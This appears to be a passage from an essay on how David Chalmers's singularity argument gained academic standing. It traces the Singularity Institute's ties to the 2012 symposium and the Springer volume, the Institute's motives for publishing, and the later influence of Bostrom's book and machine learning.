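| Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews | Technology changes too fast for people to predict or prepare for the results | It doesn't require machines that design better machines |
| Logan and Braga | Computers exceed human intelligence | AI+ is enough, even if progress stops there |
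| Thorstad | The intelligence of self-improving machines grows at an accelerating rate until it causes a break in history | It requires acceleration, while Chalmers requires only a rapid rise to superintelligence |

The definition in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews is the closest to Kurzweil's picture. The reviewer assumed that technology grows exponentially and placed the singularity at the "knee" of the curve, where it turns from nearly flat to nearly vertical. But an exponential curve has no such point, because where it appears to bend depends on where the graph ends. If a quantity doubles every year, a graph of the first ten years seems to turn upward at around year seven, and a graph of the first hundred years at around year 97.

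Thorstad, the most careful philosophical critic of the singularity, took the structure of his definition from the Springer volume, whose editors required a singularity to involve acceleration and a discontinuity. He therefore defined it partly in terms that Chalmers had tried to abandon, which makes the hypothesis easier to attack.

The Springer editors did not always keep the distance from futurism that they wanted. When they invited essays for a second volume in May 2013, they wrote of "the upcoming technological singularity", as if its arrival were no longer in doubt. The sociologist Ted Goertzel complained in a review of the first volume that its skeptics aimed much of their criticism at Kurzweil's popular work, although other chapters made more careful claims. His complaint was reasonable, since both Modis and Proudfoot concentrated on Kurzweil.

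In an abstract for the Springer project, Shulman and Armstrong said they would rely on Chalmers for their account of the intelligence explosion. They borrowed his term "motivational defeaters" to ask whether governments might choose to hold back, and suggested that an arms race could push governments to take the risk anyway. Shulman worked for the Singularity Institute, so at least one member of the futurist movement had adopted an academic philosopher's way of stating the argument.

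### The people stayed the same

The Singularity Summit prompted Chalmers to write the article, in which he thanked Shulman and Michael Vassar, the Singularity Institute's president, for their comments. He also thanked McDermott, who became one of his sharpest critics, so the acknowledgments do not show that the Institute shaped his conclusions.

Chalmers defended the possibility of an intelligence explosion well before he analyzed it. He did so in 1996 on Australian television, in a discussion with the AI researchers Rod Brooks and Doug Lenat. Of the 50 entries in his 2010 bibliography, 13 include a web address, and three of those are pieces from Yudkowsky's own site. This is unsurprising, since the debate had taken place mostly online, and using these ideas without citing them would have been worse scholarship.

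Universities and the movement also overlapped. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute was one of the two sponsors of Chalmers's lecture on the singularity at Oxford in May 2010. It was part of the university, but Bostrom and his colleagues worked closely with people from the Singularity Institute, and he wrote his commentary for the symposium with Shulman.

In the symposium, Shulman was the only author whom Chalmers listed as a Singularity Institute researcher. The Institute had a much larger share of the Springer volume. By the time the hardcover came out, the Singularity Institute had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. In MIRI's *“Singularity Hypotheses” Published* (2013), the organization counted four chapters by its researchers and associates, some of whom had since left. A count from the volume's table of contents, leaving out the editors' overview, gives these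 results:

| | People with ties to the Institute | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter authors | 5 | 26 |
| Chapters with at least one such author | 4 | 19 |
| Chapters on whether machines will become superintelligent | 1 | 4 |
| Chapters on what such machines would value | 3 | 5 |

Omohundro and Miller, who had both spoken at the Singularity Summit, wrote the other two chapters on values. So every chapter in that part of the book had an author who had worked for the Institute, been one of its associates or spoken at its conference. Yudkowsky and Michael Anissimov, a former employee, also wrote comments on skeptical chapters.

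The editors were more independent. Three of the four worked in philosophy departments, and the fourth, Amnon Eden, was a computer scientist at the University of Essex. They gave skeptics six chapters of their own. But eight of the 2012 symposium's 28 authors also wrote for the 2012 Springer volume: Bringsjord, Goertzel, Hanson, Heylighen, Kurzweil, Schmidhuber, Steinhart and Yampolskiy.

Because of these ties, the two collections are not independent judgments that the subject deserved attention, though the ties do not make any of the arguments worse.

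### What the Institute wanted from academic publishing

In early 2011, the Singularity Institute had existed for more than ten years without publishing in an established peer-reviewed journal. That August, its leaders stated openly in their *Strategic Plan* (2011) that publishing more research would make direct progress on their mission and also "improve the credibility of our organization", which would help them raise money and work with talented researchers. They named Chalmers among the Summit speakers who had gone on to produce important work relevant to that mission.

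In 2011, before he became the Institute's director later that year, Luke Muehlhauser posted *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*. (SIAI was the Institute's older abbreviation.) He noted that journal articles take a lot of time and money and that articles on websites seemed to have had more influence. He added that it was easier to collaborate with established academics and "greatly influence" them, as Shulman had been doing. The post shows that the Institute valued influencing academics, but it is not evidence that any particular academic changed his mind as a result.

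By 2012 Muehlhauser was defending academic papers. In an online exchange titled *academic papers are a terrible way to discuss Friendly AI*, he argued that busy people use peer review to decide what to read. He added that papers bring prestige with people whose opinion matters, show that an organization can do serious research, and force their authors to write clearly and cite earlier work. He said his own Springer chapter with Helm looked "much less crankish" than Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). He also said he hadn't thought to list original research as a reason, because almost all of the Institute's research took place outside papers.

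Muehlhauser also reported that comments from reviewers had significantly improved his two chapters for the Springer volume, so it would be unfair to say that the Institute wanted academic publishing only for appearances. But his account means that readers can't treat the publication of these ideas in an academic book as a sign that academics had come up with them independently.

Some of the separation between the argument and futurism came from inside the futurist movement. In its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the Singularity Institute asked donors to support its move from a "movement-building phase" into a research phase. A few months later it dropped the word "singularity" from its name.

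### Bostrom's book and machine learning

The argument has a much higher standing today than in 2010, but the symposium may not be the main reason. Two later developments are at least as important.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* reached far more readers than a special issue of a journal could. Thorstad gives Bostrom's arguments as much attention as Chalmers's, and draws on Bostrom to describe how self-improving machines might go wrong. The book probably did not depend on Chalmers's article, because Bostrom had been writing about superintelligence for more than a decade before the article appeared. But the two works are not entirely separate, since Bostrom took part in the symposium on the article and his institute had helped to host Chalmers's lecture.

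The other development is the progress of machine learning. Someone who thought human-level AI absurd in 2010 can now talk to a machine and watch it write programs. This makes Chalmers's first two premises much more believable to people who have never heard of him. It lends less support to the amplification premise, because a capable machine need not be able to design an endless series of better ones. Even so, many people who would once have rejected the first premise now consider the third.

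The timing also counts against the symposium as the main cause. If the symposium had made the argument a normal topic in philosophy, someone would probably have examined the neglected proportionality thesis within a few years. But Thorstad's detailed criticism did not appear until 2024, ten years after Bostrom's book and well after language models had become famous.

Academic treatment explains the form of the philosophical debate. Thorstad attacks a premise that Chalmers isolated, and Kirk-Giannini and Davidson defend the hypothesis against Thorstad's objections. Chalmers's influence outside philosophy is harder to establish. Thorstad writes that the singularity hypothesis influenced discussions of AI risk at many organizations, including research institutes at Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley and the AI company Anthropic, but he doesn't say which authors had that influence. The people who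 founded or funded these organizations could have learned of the idea from Bostrom's book, Yudkowsky's website or Good's original paper.

Muehlhauser began to collect the right kind of evidence in 2012, when he asked people who worked on reducing existential risks what had influenced them. Many mentioned Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste", which is about the value of all the lives the future could contain, or two chapters by Yudkowsky. The only two people he named, Nick Beckstead and Jason Matheny, had both come to the subject through Bostrom's paper. He was defending papers by Yudkowsky and Bostrom, so his silence about Chalmers means little. A similar survey of philosophers who now write about superintelligence, together with a yearly count of Chalmers's citations, would show much more clearly how many of them Chalmers brought to the subject.
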